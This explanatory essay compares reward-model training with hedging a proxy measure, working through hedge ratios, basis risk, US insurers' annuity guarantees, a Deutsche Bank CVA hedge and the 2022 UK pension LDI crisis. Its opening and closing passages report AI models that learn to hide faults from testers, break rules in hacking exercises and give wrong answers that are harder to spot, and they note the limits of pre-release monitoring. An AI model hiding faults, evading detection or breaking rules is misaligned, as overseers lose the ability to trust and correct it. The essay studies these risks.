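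*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the difficulty is greater for research whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe.

Penalising the visible sign of a fault can teach a model to hide the fault. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because it couldn't tell from ordinary pre-release testing whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR says that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

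After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment of that severity. It has since added evaluations for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise. This exercise is useful because, as with the impossible coding tasks, a model can succeed only by breaking the rules. Anthropic still finds it difficult to identify the most concerning behaviour reliably before release.

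## What does hedging an observable measure do to the obligation behind it?

Hedgers, like AI developers, act on something they can observe in the hope that what they care about will follow. An airline worried about rising jet fuel prices may buy crude oil futures, contracts that gain value when crude prices rise. It uses crude because far more people trade crude futures than anything tied to jet fuel. The airline's objective is to pay its fuel bills, and the price of crude is a proxy. Its protection depends on how closely crude and jet fuel prices move together, and on whether they keep doing so.

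### How much risk a hedge removes

Let L be the change in the cost of an obligation over the next year and F the gain on one unit of the hedge. Someone who holds h units is left with L − h × F. If σL and σF are the standard deviations of L and F, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

variance = σL² − 2hρσLσF + h²σF²

The first term is the risk without a hedge, the last is the risk the hedge brings with it, and the middle term is the part that cancels. The variance is smallest where its slope, −2ρσLσF + 2hσF², equals zero, which gives

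h = ρ × σL / σF

This h is the hedge ratio. Putting it back into the first formula leaves a variance of σL² × (1 − ρ²), so

remaining standard deviation = σL × √(1 − ρ²)

The economist Leland Johnson published this approach in 1960. Ederington's *The Hedging Performance of the New Futures Markets* (1979) used the squared correlation to measure a hedge's effectiveness, which is the share of the variance it removes.

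| Correlation | Variance removed | Standard deviation remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 14% |

A hedge with a correlation of 0.9 can be called "81% effective" because it removes 81% of the variance, but it reduces the standard deviation, the typical size of a surprise in pounds, by only 56%. Halving the standard deviation requires a correlation of 0.87.

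The minimum-variance hedge also doesn't account for the expected return on the hedged position (Chen, 2003). It therefore suits someone who cares only about risk, or who expects the hedge to break even on average.

### When the relationship changes

Hedgers usually estimate the hedge ratio from past prices, as the slope of a regression line. Suppose the obligation and the hedge are equally volatile and have had a correlation of 0.9, so the company sets a ratio of 0.9. The table shows how much of the original standard deviation remains if the correlation then changes, both for this ratio and for a more cautious ratio of 0.5.

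| Later correlation | Remaining with a ratio of 0.9 | Remaining with a ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 87% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 120% | 102% |
| 0 | 135% | 112% |

At a correlation of 0.5 the larger hedge barely helps, and below 0.45 the company would be safer without it. When the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the best hedge ratio also falls to 0.45, so the company is holding twice the best amount. Because the variance is a parabola in h, that is as risky as holding no hedge.

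This can happen even if the correlation stays at 0.9. If the hedge becomes twice as volatile, the best hedge ratio halves, and a hedge still set at the old ratio loses its whole benefit. A smaller hedge limits the harm from wrong estimates but gives up some protection if they are right.

### Why accept basis risk?

A farmer could avoid basis risk by insuring the crop itself. But the insurer would have to inspect the fields after every claim, a fully insured farmer would have less reason to weed and irrigate, and farmers who knew their land was poor would be the most eager to buy. Index insurance pays according to a measure such as rainfall at a nearby weather station. This is much cheaper to run, and the farmer can't change the rainfall. The drawback is that rain may reach the weather station and miss the farm.

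Suppose a crop is worth £100 in four years out of five and £40 in the fifth. An index policy pays £60 in one year out of five and costs £15 a year, which is the average payout of £12 plus 25% for the insurer's costs. The policy pays in three quarters of the bad years, so losses and payouts have a correlation of 0.69.

| Outcome | Probability | Income without insurance | Income with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
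| Good crop, no payout | 75% | £100 | £85 |
| Bad crop, payout | 15% | £40 | £85 |
| Good crop, payout | 5% | £100 | £145 |
| Bad crop, no payout | 5% | £40 | £25 |

Insurance lowers the standard deviation of the farmer's income from £24 to £19, so by the usual measure it has worked. But the worst outcome has fallen from £40 to £25, because one year in twenty the farmer loses both the crop and the premium. If the family needs £30 to get through the year, it was safe without insurance and now has a 5% chance of falling short. A very cautious farmer could therefore reasonably refuse the policy, even though it lowers the standard deviation. Half as much cover at half the price would be better, with a standard deviation of £18 and a worst outcome of £32.50.

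Pension funds face a similar choice over longevity risk, the risk that their members live longer than expected. A fund can pay an insurer to take on the risk for its own members, but the insurer has to study their records, and the fund may know more about their health than the records show. The fund can instead buy a contract that pays out when national death rates fall faster than expected. National statistics are public, the fund can't influence them, and many investors can trade the same contract.

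The basis risk then depends heavily on the size of the fund. Suppose each retired member has an 80% chance of surviving ten years. The national survival rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the members' survival rate differs from it only by chance.

| Members | Standard deviation of the fund's survival rate | Correlation with the national rate | Standard deviation remaining after the best hedge |
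|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 0.45 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 0.85 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 0.98 | 20% |

In a fund of 100 people, a few unusually long lives matter more than changes in national survival. Hedging with the index works well for a large fund only if its members follow the national trend. Their survival might drift away from it if, for example, they are better paid than average. If that drift had a standard deviation of 1 point, the best hedge would leave 47% of the risk in the fund of 10,000, and at least 45% however large the fund.

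The hedger gives up some accuracy for a measure that is cheap and hard to manipulate. This can be sensible when the index tracks something real, such as rainfall or deaths. But many institutions hedge a number that regulators or accountants calculate by formula, and a formula can leave out a risk entirely.

### The guarantees of US life insurers

Variable annuities are savings products that combine a mutual fund with a guaranteed minimum return. They made up $1.5 trillion, or 35%, of US life insurers' liabilities in 2015 (Koijen and Yogo, 2022, *The Fragility of Market Risk Insurance*). If an insurer guarantees 4% a year and the fund returns 2%, the insurer must make up the other 2%. The average guarantee on annuities sold in 2007 was 4%, about two percentage points more than US government bonds yielded a few years later (Li and Wenning, 2026, *From Long to Short*).

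These guarantees become more expensive when share prices or interest rates fall. Duration, the usual measure of sensitivity to interest rates, is roughly the percentage by which a value rises when rates fall by one percentage point. Li and Wenning cite an estimate of 9 to 17 years for the guarantees. The corporate bonds that make up most of the insurers' investments have an average duration of 7 to 8 years. A one-point fall in rates would therefore add about $13 million to the cost of $100 million of guarantees with a duration of 13 years, but only about $7.5 million to the value of $100 million of the bonds.

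Until 2009, regulators largely treated the guarantees as if they carried no interest-rate risk. A new rule, Actuarial Guideline 43, then changed how insurers calculated their reserves, the sums they must set aside for future payments. Reserves for some guarantees now responded to interest rates, and Sen (2023), in *Regulatory Limits to Risk Management*, calls these guarantees "risk sensitive". Sen calls the guarantees whose reserves did not respond "partially risk sensitive".

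| Class | What the insurer guarantees | Reserves respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Risk sensitive | Minimum yearly withdrawals, or a minimum account value at a set date | Interest rates and share prices |
| Partially risk sensitive | A minimum retirement income, or a minimum payment on death | Share prices only |

The two classes carry broadly similar economic risks. Li and Wenning explain that a guarantee's treatment depended on which of two valuation methods determined its reserve, which in turn depended on details of the product and the contract. The rule change is therefore unusually informative, because it altered what insurers had to report about interest-rate risk for only one class.

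Sen examined records of insurers' individual derivative positions. After the change, insurers hedged much more of the interest-rate risk on risk-sensitive guarantees but did not do the same for the partially risk-sensitive ones. They increased their hedging of share prices by similar amounts for both, so they were able to hedge the partially risk-sensitive guarantees and chose which risks to cover. They didn't make up the difference by buying bonds, and Sen concludes that they remained exposed to substantial interest-rate risk.

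Insurers already hedged some guarantees more than others before the rule changed. In an earlier Society of Actuaries survey, all the insurers hedged their withdrawal guarantees in some way, while between 54% and 72% hedged the other kinds. Comparing the two classes only after 2009 could therefore have been misleading. Sen's evidence is stronger because it shows how hedging of each risk changed when the rule did.

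### Why a real hedge can look like a risk

The minimum-variance formula helps to explain the insurers' behaviour. Suppose an insurer has $100 million of partially risk-sensitive guarantees with a duration of 13, and offsets them with interest-rate swaps, derivatives that gain value when rates fall and lose it when rates rise. The table shows how a one-point rise in rates changes the insurer's capital (its assets minus its liabilities), leaving out the rest of its business.

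| | Without swaps | With swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the true cost of the guarantees | −$13 million | −$13 million |
| Change in the reported reserve | 0 | 0 |
| Gain or loss on swaps | 0 | −$13 million |
| Change in true capital | +$13 million | 0 |
| Change in reported capital | 0 | −$13 million |

The swaps remove the real risk but make reported capital move with interest rates. If the aim is to keep reported capital steady, the hedge ratio depends on the correlation between the reported reserve and interest rates. That correlation is zero, so the best hedge ratio is also zero. An insurer could follow the formula perfectly and leave its obligation to customers unhedged.

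Hedge accounting is a partial remedy that matches the gains and losses on a hedge with those on the thing it protects. But Van Dam, Reback and colleagues, a group of actuaries, say in *Hedging and Risk Management* (2024) that insurers often can't qualify for one main form of it.

Under the 2009 rule, insurers hedged a real risk on the first class much more than before, and Sen's results don't show that they took on more interest-rate risk in the second class to compensate. On this evidence, the measured risk fell and the unmeasured risk stayed the same, so the rule was still an improvement, though a smaller one than the insurers' reported figures would suggest. The rule would have displaced risk only if it had led them to sell more of the guarantees whose interest-rate risk it left out, or to hedge them less.

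Lockwood, Onken and Wu (2022), in *Variable annuity hedging under the U.S. statutory framework*, report that recent changes had reduced the conflict between the formulas used to value variable annuities. They also describe growing interest in hedges that directly protect regulatory capital and the ability to pay dividends. An insurer with that aim still relies on the formula to choose which risks to hedge, but a better formula makes mistakes in that choice less costly.

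### When the risk moves to customers

Insurers can also reduce their exposure by changing what they sell. A twenty-year life insurance policy adds a long-dated obligation whose value depends on interest rates, while a policy that an employer buys for its staff and renews each year adds almost none. Li and Wenning argue that insurers who could not fully hedge their variable annuities moved from long-term life policies to these yearly employer policies.

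In their model, an insurer that is exposed to falling rates multiplies its usual price for a policy by

(1 + x × policy duration) / (1 + x × asset duration)

where x is larger when the insurer is more exposed, dislikes risk more or faces more uncertain interest rates. Take x = 0.01 and an asset duration of 7.5. A policy with a duration of 15 then costs 7% more than it would from an insurer with no exposure, and a policy with a duration of 1 costs 6% less. Customers buy fewer of the long policies, which keeps the insurer's interest-rate risk from growing.

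Li and Wenning tested this with insurers' annual filings from 2005 to 2023 and monthly prices for life insurance. When interest rates were low, insurers with large variable annuity businesses raised the price of twenty-year policies relative to ten-year ones, compared with other insurers. They also shifted towards employers' policies. Both effects were stronger among insurers with risk-sensitive guarantees, whose reserves now moved with interest rates. A more accurate measure had therefore encouraged insurers to buy more derivatives, which pass the risk to someone who has agreed to take it, and to sell less long-term cover, which leaves some families to bear the risk of an early death themselves.

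The second response could be large. Individual life insurance in force fell from a peak of 150.4% of US GDP to a low of 107%, and three quarters of the fall came from insurers with large variable annuity businesses. Employers' policies typically cover only one or two years' salary, so they don't fill the gap well. But Li and Wenning don't separate the effects of insurers offering less and households wanting less, so the fall doesn't measure displaced risk. The exposed insurers were also larger than the others and had two to three times the leverage, which gave them further reasons to behave differently. Comparing insurers with and without risk-sensitive guarantees is more convincing, because both groups sold variable annuities.

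Existing customers could end up with more of the risk too. Li and Wenning cite work by Barbu showing that insurers reduced their exposure by having customers exchange variable annuities for less generous products. A customer who gives up a guarantee in this way bears the losses it would have covered.

### A bank that hedged its capital charge

Banks have a related problem when a company owes them money on a derivative and might default. They mark down the derivative's value to allow for this risk, by an amount called the credit valuation adjustment (CVA). Basel III, the international banking rules drawn up after the 2008 crisis, requires banks to hold capital against the risk that the adjustment will grow. Banks can reduce the capital they must hold by buying credit default swaps, which pay out if a named borrower defaults and gain value when default looks more likely.

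Deutsche Bank lost €94 million on such swaps in the first half of 2013, according to Risk.net's *Deutsche Bank loses €94 million on CVA mismatch*. A spokesman attributed the loss to a difference between how regulators and accountants view the hedges. The swaps had reduced the bank's capital requirements, as intended, but their losses counted against its reported profit.

Suppose a small rise in default risk adds €10 million to the exposure in the regulators' formula but only €4 million to the loss in the bank's accounts. The bank buys swaps that would gain €10 million, enough to cover the regulators' figure.

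| | Reported profit without swaps | Reported profit with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk rises | −€4 million | +€6 million |
| Default risk falls by the same amount | +€4 million | −€6 million |

The swaps fully hedge the capital charge, yet reported profit swings by €6 million in either direction instead of €4 million. The earlier rule about holding too much of a hedge applies here. Judged by the accounts, the bank has bought two and a half times the best amount of swaps, so it has more risk than it would with none.

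Traders at other banks still thought Deutsche Bank had made a good decision. In *Deutsche Bank's €94 million CVA loss was "good business", dealers say*, they pointed out that the capital saving was bigger than the loss. The bank reported further losses on these hedges in the third quarter. A later Risk.net report, *Deutsche curbs CVA charges to record low*, describes a quarter in which additional hedges helped cut the base for the bank's CVA charge by 26.4%, to €3.9 billion.

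We can't tell from the 2013 loss whether the hedge made the bank safer, because the accounts are also a proxy. If they understated how much the bank could lose from defaults, the swaps protected it against a real risk, and the €94 million was the cost of that protection in a period when the risk fell. If the accounts were right, the bank had bought more protection than it needed and was in effect betting that its customers' credit would get worse. To find out which, someone would have to estimate what the bank would actually lose if those customers defaulted and compare that with what the swaps would pay.

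## Did hedging the calculated value of pensions make pension funds safer?

A defined benefit pension pays a retired employee an income based on salary and length of service. In the UK, the employer pays contributions into a separate fund, and trustees invest the money and pay the pensions. Many trustees hedge the calculated value of these promises using liability-driven investment (LDI). By the end of 2021, about 60% of private-sector schemes used LDI, and it covered £1.4 trillion of liabilities, according to the Work and Pensions Committee's *Defined benefit pensions with Liability Driven Investments* (2023), a report by British MPs. LDI made the calculated deficits steadier. But in September 2022 it left funds needing cash faster than some could raise it, and the Bank of England had to step in.

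### How a pension becomes a single number

Suppose a fund has promised someone £10,000 a year for 25 years and holds £180,000 to pay for it. The calculated value of the promise depends on the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Total the pensioner receives | Calculated value | Position of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £250,000 | £195,200 | £15,200 deficit |
| 3% | £250,000 | £174,100 | £5,900 surplus |
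| 4% | £250,000 | £156,200 | £23,800 surplus |

Trustees must do this calculation at least every three years. The law requires them to choose the discount rate prudently, considering the returns they expect on the fund's investments, the yields on high-quality bonds, or both. Most base it on the yields of gilts, which are UK government bonds, so the calculated value falls when gilt yields rise. If the fund is in deficit, the trustees must draw up a recovery plan, which often requires the employer to contribute more. Since the early 2000s, accounting standards have also required companies to report pension deficits on their balance sheets, calculated using the yields of highly rated bonds.

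Actuaries used to pay less attention to market prices. In the 1980s and 1990s, they commonly smoothed the value of a fund's assets and discounted its liabilities at an assumed long-term return (Chambers, Barnes and colleagues, 2005, *Liability Driven Benchmarks for UK Defined Benefit Pension Schemes*). Funds put more and more money into shares, and in good years some employers temporarily stopped contributing. When share prices fell between 2000 and 2003, many funds' finances deteriorated severely.

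### How LDI hedges the number

A fund can hedge the calculated value with gilts, but a fund in deficit can't afford enough gilts to match all its liabilities, and gilts may earn too little to close the deficit. Borrowing can address both problems. The Work and Pensions Committee gives the example of a fund with £100 of liabilities and £90 of assets. If it puts £50 into an LDI fund that borrows enough to hold £100 of gilts, it can hedge all its liabilities and still invest the remaining £40 in shares or other assets with higher expected returns.

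A fund can borrow through a repo, or sale and repurchase agreement. It sells gilts to a bank, agrees to buy them back later at a fixed price, and spends the cash on more gilts. A fund can get a similar effect from an interest rate swap, in which it receives a fixed rate of interest and pays one that varies with the market. Both positions lose value when yields rise, and the fund must then hand over cash or gilts as collateral.

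Suppose a fund has liabilities of £100 million with a duration of 20, so they fall by about £20 million when yields rise by one percentage point. It hedges 70% of this risk with swaps, and its other assets don't respond to yields.

| | Yields rise one point | Yields fall one point |
|---|---|---|
| Change in liabilities | −£20 million | +£20 million |
| Gain or loss on swaps | −£14 million | +£14 million |
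| Change in the fund's position without swaps | +£20 million | −£20 million |
| Change in the fund's position with swaps | +£6 million | −£6 million |
| Cash the fund pays or receives | Pays £14 million | Receives £14 million |

The swaps reduce the movement in the fund's calculated position by 70%. But when yields rise, the fund has to find £14 million in cash at short notice, even though its calculated position improves by £6 million. The fall in its liabilities doesn't provide this cash, because it only lowers the calculated cost of pensions due decades from now.

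### The critics' case

In June 2022, three months before the crisis, Clacher and Keating (2022) argued in *Liability Driven Investment* that pension funds were hedging the wrong thing. The trustees' primary duty is to pay pensions when they fall due. Discount rates don't affect the size or timing of a pension, so hedging them only manages the deficit the fund reports on a valuation date. They accept that hedging inflation can be legitimate, because many pensions rise with prices.

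They call this "the perfect illustration of Goodhart's Law". The original goal was to provide the highest pension for the lowest cost, with a high level of certainty. They say the Pensions Regulator and some trustees and advisers ended up providing "the lowest pension at the highest cost" because they were trying to avoid deficits on valuation dates.

Their argument is partly about who bears the risk. When a fund reports a deficit, the employer is pressed to contribute more. Hedging makes deficits less volatile but raises the cost of each pension, so the scheme looks like poor value. The employer then replaces it with individual savings accounts, in which employees bear the risk of bad investments and of outliving their money. If hedging did cause schemes to close, it moved risk onto younger workers, whose lost pensions don't appear in any fund's liabilities.

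The share of schemes in which nobody was building up new benefits rose from about 12% in 2006 to 51% in 2022. But longer lives and new legal requirements had also made these pensions more expensive, and their decline began before LDI was common. It is hard to say how much of the decline hedging caused.

To estimate what hedging had cost, Clacher and Keating took the 137 large schemes in the Regulator's June 2019 survey and calculated how they would have fared by May 2022 if they had kept the same investments. By the conventional measure, the schemes had hedged 59% of their interest-rate risk. The 20-year gilt yield rose from 1.49% to 2.15%, which reduced their liabilities by £78 billion, but their bonds and derivatives lost about as much. Their assets would have been worth 101% of their liabilities. Without hedging, and with 60% of their money in shares and 40% in bonds, the figure would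 have been 117%.

This estimate is weak evidence about whether hedging was a good idea, because yields rose over the period and any hedge against falling yields would have lost money. By similar arithmetic, if yields had fallen by the same amount and share prices hadn't moved, the 60/40 portfolio would have gone from 96.5% funded to about 90%. When the Regulator points out that hedged schemes had earned higher returns while yields were falling, Clacher and Keating themselves object that nobody should expect to profit from a hedge. By the same reasoning, a loss on a hedge doesn't show that it was a mistake.

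The comparison also changes two things at once, one of which is how much the schemes held in shares. The surveyed schemes gained £13.5 billion from an 18% rise in share prices, which implies they held about £75 billion of shares. With 60% of their £620 billion of net assets in shares, they would have held £372 billion and gained £67 billion. So about half of the difference between the two outcomes came from owning more shares.

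Clacher and Keating also argue that index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation, are a poor hedge for inflation. Between April 2017 and April 2022, retail prices rose by 20.2%, but an index-linked gilt maturing in 2068 lost 17.1%. This evidence fits poorly with their main argument, because a fund that holds the gilt until 2068 still receives payments that rise with inflation. The price in the meantime matters mainly for the calculated value, which they say trustees should ignore. Their stronger objection is that funds paid so much for many index-linked gilts that, if they held them to maturity, they were certain to get back less than they had paid, after inflation.

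### The defenders' case

Yields affect whether a fund can pay its pensions, even though they don't determine how much it owes. The fund that holds £180,000 and owes £10,000 a year for 25 years needs to earn about 2.7% a year. If gilts yield 3%, it can buy gilts that cover every payment and have money left over. If they yield 2%, it has to take more risk or ask the employer for help. Lower yields therefore make the same pensions more expensive to secure for any fund that hasn't yet bought the assets it needs.

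*Hedging Pension Plan Funding Ratio* (Palin and Speed, 2003) gives the theory behind this. Two investments that always pay the same amounts at the same times should have the same price, so a fixed pension is worth the price of bonds that make the same payments. Shares may be expected to earn more, but only because someone bears the risk that they won't, so holding them doesn't make the pension cheaper.

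Palin and Speed also argue that hedging is good for the employer's shareholders. If a company's pension fund sells shares and buys bonds, the company can borrow money to buy back its own shares, which leaves shareholders with about the same overall risk. The company may also save tax and management costs, and its pensioners get more security. Their practical example is the retailer Boots, which moved its final salary scheme entirely into bonds.

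The market value matters more when the employer might fail. A fund with a healthy employer can wait for share prices to recover, but if the employer goes bankrupt, the fund may have to rely on the assets it has that day. The Pension Protection Fund, a public body, compensates members when an insolvent employer leaves an underfunded scheme. In their evidence to the Work and Pensions Committee, Clacher and Keating accepted that a present value is appropriate at that point, but they objected to using one for open schemes that expect to pay pensions for many years.

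Another witness, the Pensions and Lifetime Savings Association, defended LDI, saying that without it employers and sometimes members would probably have had to pay higher and less predictable contributions. The economist David Blake thought advisers made a serious error by not unwinding the hedges once it was clear that interest rates would rise. Some actuaries replied that schemes were trying to avoid betting on interest rates, much as people do when they fix their mortgage at a rate they can afford.

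Even a perfect hedge of the calculated value leaves some risk to the pensions. Chambers and colleagues point out that a fund can match only the payments it expects to make, which may differ from those it ends up owing. Members may live longer than expected, retire at different times or get larger pay rises. Chambers and colleagues assume that such uncertainties add about 3% a year to the mismatch between a large scheme's assets and liabilities. Once they include these risks, raising the share of matching assets from about 85% to 100% hardly reduces total risk.

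The total of several independent risks is the square root of the sum of their squares. If investments contribute a mismatch of 1% and everything else contributes 3%, the total is √(1² + 3²), or 3.16%. Removing the investment risk reduces it only to 3%. A fund that gives up expected returns to hedge the last few percent may therefore be paying a lot for a very small reduction in total risk.

The two sides mostly have different funds in mind. For a closed fund with a weak employer, the market value of the pensions is a good guide to whether members will get their money. It's a much poorer guide for an open fund with a strong employer and contributions that cover most of its payments. The Work and Pensions Committee similarly concluded that managing volatility through LDI may suit mature schemes but isn't obviously appropriate for open ones. Neither argument shows whether borrowing was a sensible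 way to hedge, because a fund can accept market values as the right measure and still run short of cash.

### How a solvent fund can run out of cash

A fund is solvent if its assets are worth more than its liabilities, and liquid if it can raise cash when it needs to. People often expect solvency and liquidity to fail together, as in a bank run. In *LASH Risk and Interest Rates*, Alfaro, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) studied hedges that require cash when solvency improves. They call the danger "liquidity after solvency hedging", or LASH risk.

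Their classic case is Metallgesellschaft, a German energy company that guaranteed its customers fuel prices for years ahead. Rising energy prices would have made the guarantees ruinous, so the company hedged with derivatives that gained value when prices rose. When prices fell in 1993, the guarantees became cheaper to honour, but the company had to make cash payments on the derivatives, which led to its failure.

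Alfaro and colleagues measured the same risk in UK institutions other than banks. They used regulatory records of nearly all sterling repo and swap positions from 2019 to 2023, and collected balance sheets for 100 pension funds by hand. Pension funds and the LDI funds they invested in held most of the risk. When this risk peaked, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would have required almost as much cash as UK pension funds and insurers held in total.

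The risk from rising interest rates was largest when rates were low and had a long way to rise. Because the funds had hedged only part of their exposure, falling rates increased their deficits and gave them a reason to hedge more. In the statistical model, a one-percentage-point fall in the ten-year gilt yield over a quarter was associated with a 133% increase in an institution's LASH risk, after allowing for the mechanical effect of yields on existing contracts. The increase was only 44% for institutions whose assets were one standard deviation longer in duration, because falling yields hurt their finances less.

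Dutch pension funds faced the same problem. *Pension Liquidity Risk* (Jansen, Klingler and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from 2012 to 2022, found that funds in worse financial condition used swaps more heavily. During sharp rises in interest rates, calls for collateral averaged about 3% of a fund's total assets and exceeded 6% in extreme cases, according to the Frankfurt School's summary of the research, *Pension Liquidity Risks* (2026). Many funds didn't have that much cash, so they sold safe medium-term government bonds, mostly German and Dutch, which pushed down the prices of those bonds.

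The head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority told the Work and Pensions Committee that Dutch funds had hedged about 50% of their interest-rate risk, compared with about 85% in the UK. Dutch funds also traded in the much larger euro bond market, while British defined benefit schemes owned about 90% of all index-linked gilts. When the British schemes needed to sell, there were few other large holders to buy.

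### September 2022

On Friday 23 September 2022, the UK government announced large fiscal changes, known as the mini-budget. Long-term gilt yields rose by 0.3 percentage points that day, and 30-year yields rose by another 0.5 points on Monday. On Tuesday, 30-year yields rose by 0.67 points between morning and evening. The Bank of England heard that several LDI funds were likely to have assets worth less than their debts and would have to start winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to them would then probably sell the gilts they held as collateral, which would push yields up further and trigger more calls for cash.

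The Bank announced emergency gilt purchases on 28 September. It bought £19.3 billion of gilts by 14 October, which gave funds time to raise cash and reduce their borrowing. It had sold all of them by 12 January 2023, at a profit of £3.8 billion.

Alfaro and colleagues tested whether the hedges had contributed to the crisis. They compared each institution's LASH risk on 30 August, before the turmoil, with its gilt sales over the 16 trading days from 23 September. The quarter of institutions with the most risk sold over £25 billion of gilts, while the quarter with the least bought about £15 billion. An institution with one standard deviation more risk sold 15% more gilts a day. Among pension and LDI funds alone, the figure was 10%, so the result doesn't just reflect differences between pension funds and other kinds of investor.

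Alfaro and colleagues also estimated how these sales affected yields. They scored each gilt by how heavily the riskiest institutions had used it as collateral, as a proxy for how much of it those institutions were likely to sell. If a gilt's score was one standard deviation higher, its yield rose by an extra 4.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day, or about 66 basis points over the 16 days. Because the estimate compares similar gilts on the same day, it shows that forced selling hit some gilts harder than others. It doesn't measure how much of the rise in the whole market came from LDI, and Alfaro and colleagues say that LASH risk amplified the initial shock but wasn't its root cause.

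Pension funds' solvency improved during the crisis because rising yields reduced their liabilities by more than the hedges lost. But the funds couldn't use this improvement as collateral for loans, because a fund can't pledge a reduction in what it owes to pensioners. Only about half of the institutions active in swaps had used the repo market before the crisis, so the rest had no established way of borrowing against their gilts. Lenders were also short of capacity, and the cost of overnight repo borrowing jumped by more than 30 basis points relative to other short-term rates.

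Small pension schemes often shared a pooled LDI fund, and these funds had particular trouble. An extra standard deviation of LASH risk increased a pooled fund's daily sales by 93% more than it increased other institutions' sales. Some pooled funds let investors buy or sell only once a week, which some trustees didn't learn until the crisis. But pooled funds made only about 15% of all pension and LDI fund sales, so they can't account for the crisis on their own.

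### Did the funds end up better off?

Most pension funds became safer by the calculated measure. The Pension Protection Fund estimated that the schemes' combined surplus rose from £193 billion to £358 billion between March 2022 and March 2023, even though their assets lost about £400 billion during 2022. The surplus rose because of the risk that funds had left unhedged. A fund that had hedged everything would have needed even more cash and gained nothing from the fall in its liabilities.

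Some funds lost out. In the earlier example, suppose the fund pays the £14 million but can't afford to keep its swaps. If yields then fall back to where they started, its liabilities rise by £20 million and it has no swaps to offset this, so it ends up £14 million worse off than before. The consultancy Lane, Clark & Peacock identified this kind of loss as one way the crisis could have damaged real schemes. Other funds had to sell assets at depressed prices.

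Nobody knows how common such losses were. Clacher and Keating told the Work and Pensions Committee that almost a third of the 350 schemes they examined were less well funded than before, and that 22% were in deficit, compared with the Pension Protection Fund's estimate of 13.4%. The committee doubted the official figures, so it asked the government for a detailed account, including how schemes with and without LDI had fared.

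We also can't observe what would have happened without the Bank's purchases, so improved solvency alone doesn't show that hedging made funds safer. For most of the period before 2022, LDI protected funds against falling yields, which were a real threat to closed schemes with weak employers. But it also exposed them to a risk of running out of cash, which their calculated deficits didn't reflect. Many could have kept most of the protection with less borrowing and more cash, though their expected returns would have been lower.

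### Larger buffers

The authorities had noticed part of the problem. In 2018, the Bank of England considered whether the pension funds that used the most derivatives could withstand a rise of one percentage point in gilt yields, and it judged the system resilient. A survey of large schemes followed in 2019, but nobody set up regular data collection. In 2022, thirty-year gilt yields rose by 1.3 percentage points within days. The small schemes in pooled funds, which the earlier work had largely overlooked, came under the most pressure. The Work and Pensions Committee called the 2018 and 2019 work a missed opportunity. It also criticised the Pensions Regulator for encouraging trustees to use complex products despite the regulator's doubts about how well some schemes were run.

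In March 2023, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a sudden rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, with a further buffer for everyday movements. If that buffer is one point, a fund needs to withstand a total rise of 3.5 points. Pension schemes should be able to supply more collateral within five days, and those that can't should hold larger buffers.

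These requirements limit how much a fund can borrow. Suppose an LDI fund holds gilts with a duration of 20. If it has £25 of its own money for every £100 of gilts, a rise in gilt yields of about 1.4 percentage points would leave it with nothing. With £50 for every £100, it could withstand a rise of about 3.5 points. For the scheme with £90 of assets and £100 of liabilities, putting £50 into the LDI fund instead of £25 reduces the money left for shares and similar investments from £65 to £40. The Government Actuary warned that larger buffers could lower expected returns and delay schemes in reaching their funding goals.

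A buffer also has to allow for what other funds will do. If most funds hold the same hedge, a rise in yields forces them to sell the same gilts at the same time, and a fund with enough cash for the first rise may not have enough for the further rise these sales cause. The government was planning funding rules that would require mature schemes to rely very little on their employers, and the Regulator's proposals steered such schemes towards gilts and LDI. The committee feared this would push even more schemes into the same investments, and asked the government to halt the plans until it had assessed their effect on financial stability and on open schemes.

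## How far does the comparison with hedging hold?

No published work seems to compare hedging directly with training against a reward model, but finance and economics have results that bear on both.

A hedge and a reward model both rely on a correlation observed under past conditions. A crude oil hedge protects an airline against rising fuel prices only while jet fuel prices follow crude, and a reward model is reliable only while the policy's outputs resemble the ones raters judged. Both leave some problems unmeasured, such as the interest-rate risk that US insurers' reserves left out and the falsehoods that raters don't notice. They can also create new risks. Liability-driven investment left pension funds needing cash when yields rose, and training on human approval made some models' wrong answers harder to spot.

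### What happens to the errors

A farmer who buys rainfall insurance takes whatever error the weather station produces, whereas an optimiser selects for outputs that the reward model overrates.

Hedgers can make the same mistake by choosing the hedge that looks best among many candidates. Suppose a company tests 100 possible hedges on 20 months of past prices, and each has a true correlation of 0.5 with the company's costs. If the estimates are independent, the best-looking hedge will show a correlation of about 0.82 in that sample. The company would expect this hedge to leave 57% of the original standard deviation in its costs, but it would actually leave at least 87%.

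A hedge is also meant to reduce variance, while training is meant to raise an average. At a correlation of 0.5, a hedge removes only 13% of the standard deviation, but mild optimisation against a reward model achieves about half the gain that a perfect one would. A weak proxy is therefore more useful to a developer than to a hedger, at least at first. However, a hedger can calculate the best size of the hedge from the correlation and the two volatilities, while a developer needs more than the correlation to know when to stop optimising.

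Hedgers usually find out eventually whether their hedge worked. An airline gets its fuel bill, and a pension fund either pays its pensions or doesn't, though it may take decades to find out. Developers can tell that a model has failed when a program it wrote crashes, but they may never learn that it gave plausible false advice if nobody checks it.

### A trader under a loss limit

In finance, the closest case to reward optimisation is a trader who seeks the highest return that a value-at-risk (VaR) limit allows. A position's 99% VaR is the loss it has a 1% chance of exceeding over a given period.

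Suppose a position gains £10 with probability 99.1% and loses £1,000 with probability 0.9%. It gains 91p on average. Value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level excludes the loss because its probability is below 1%, so the position would pass any limit on 99% VaR, even at a thousand times the size.

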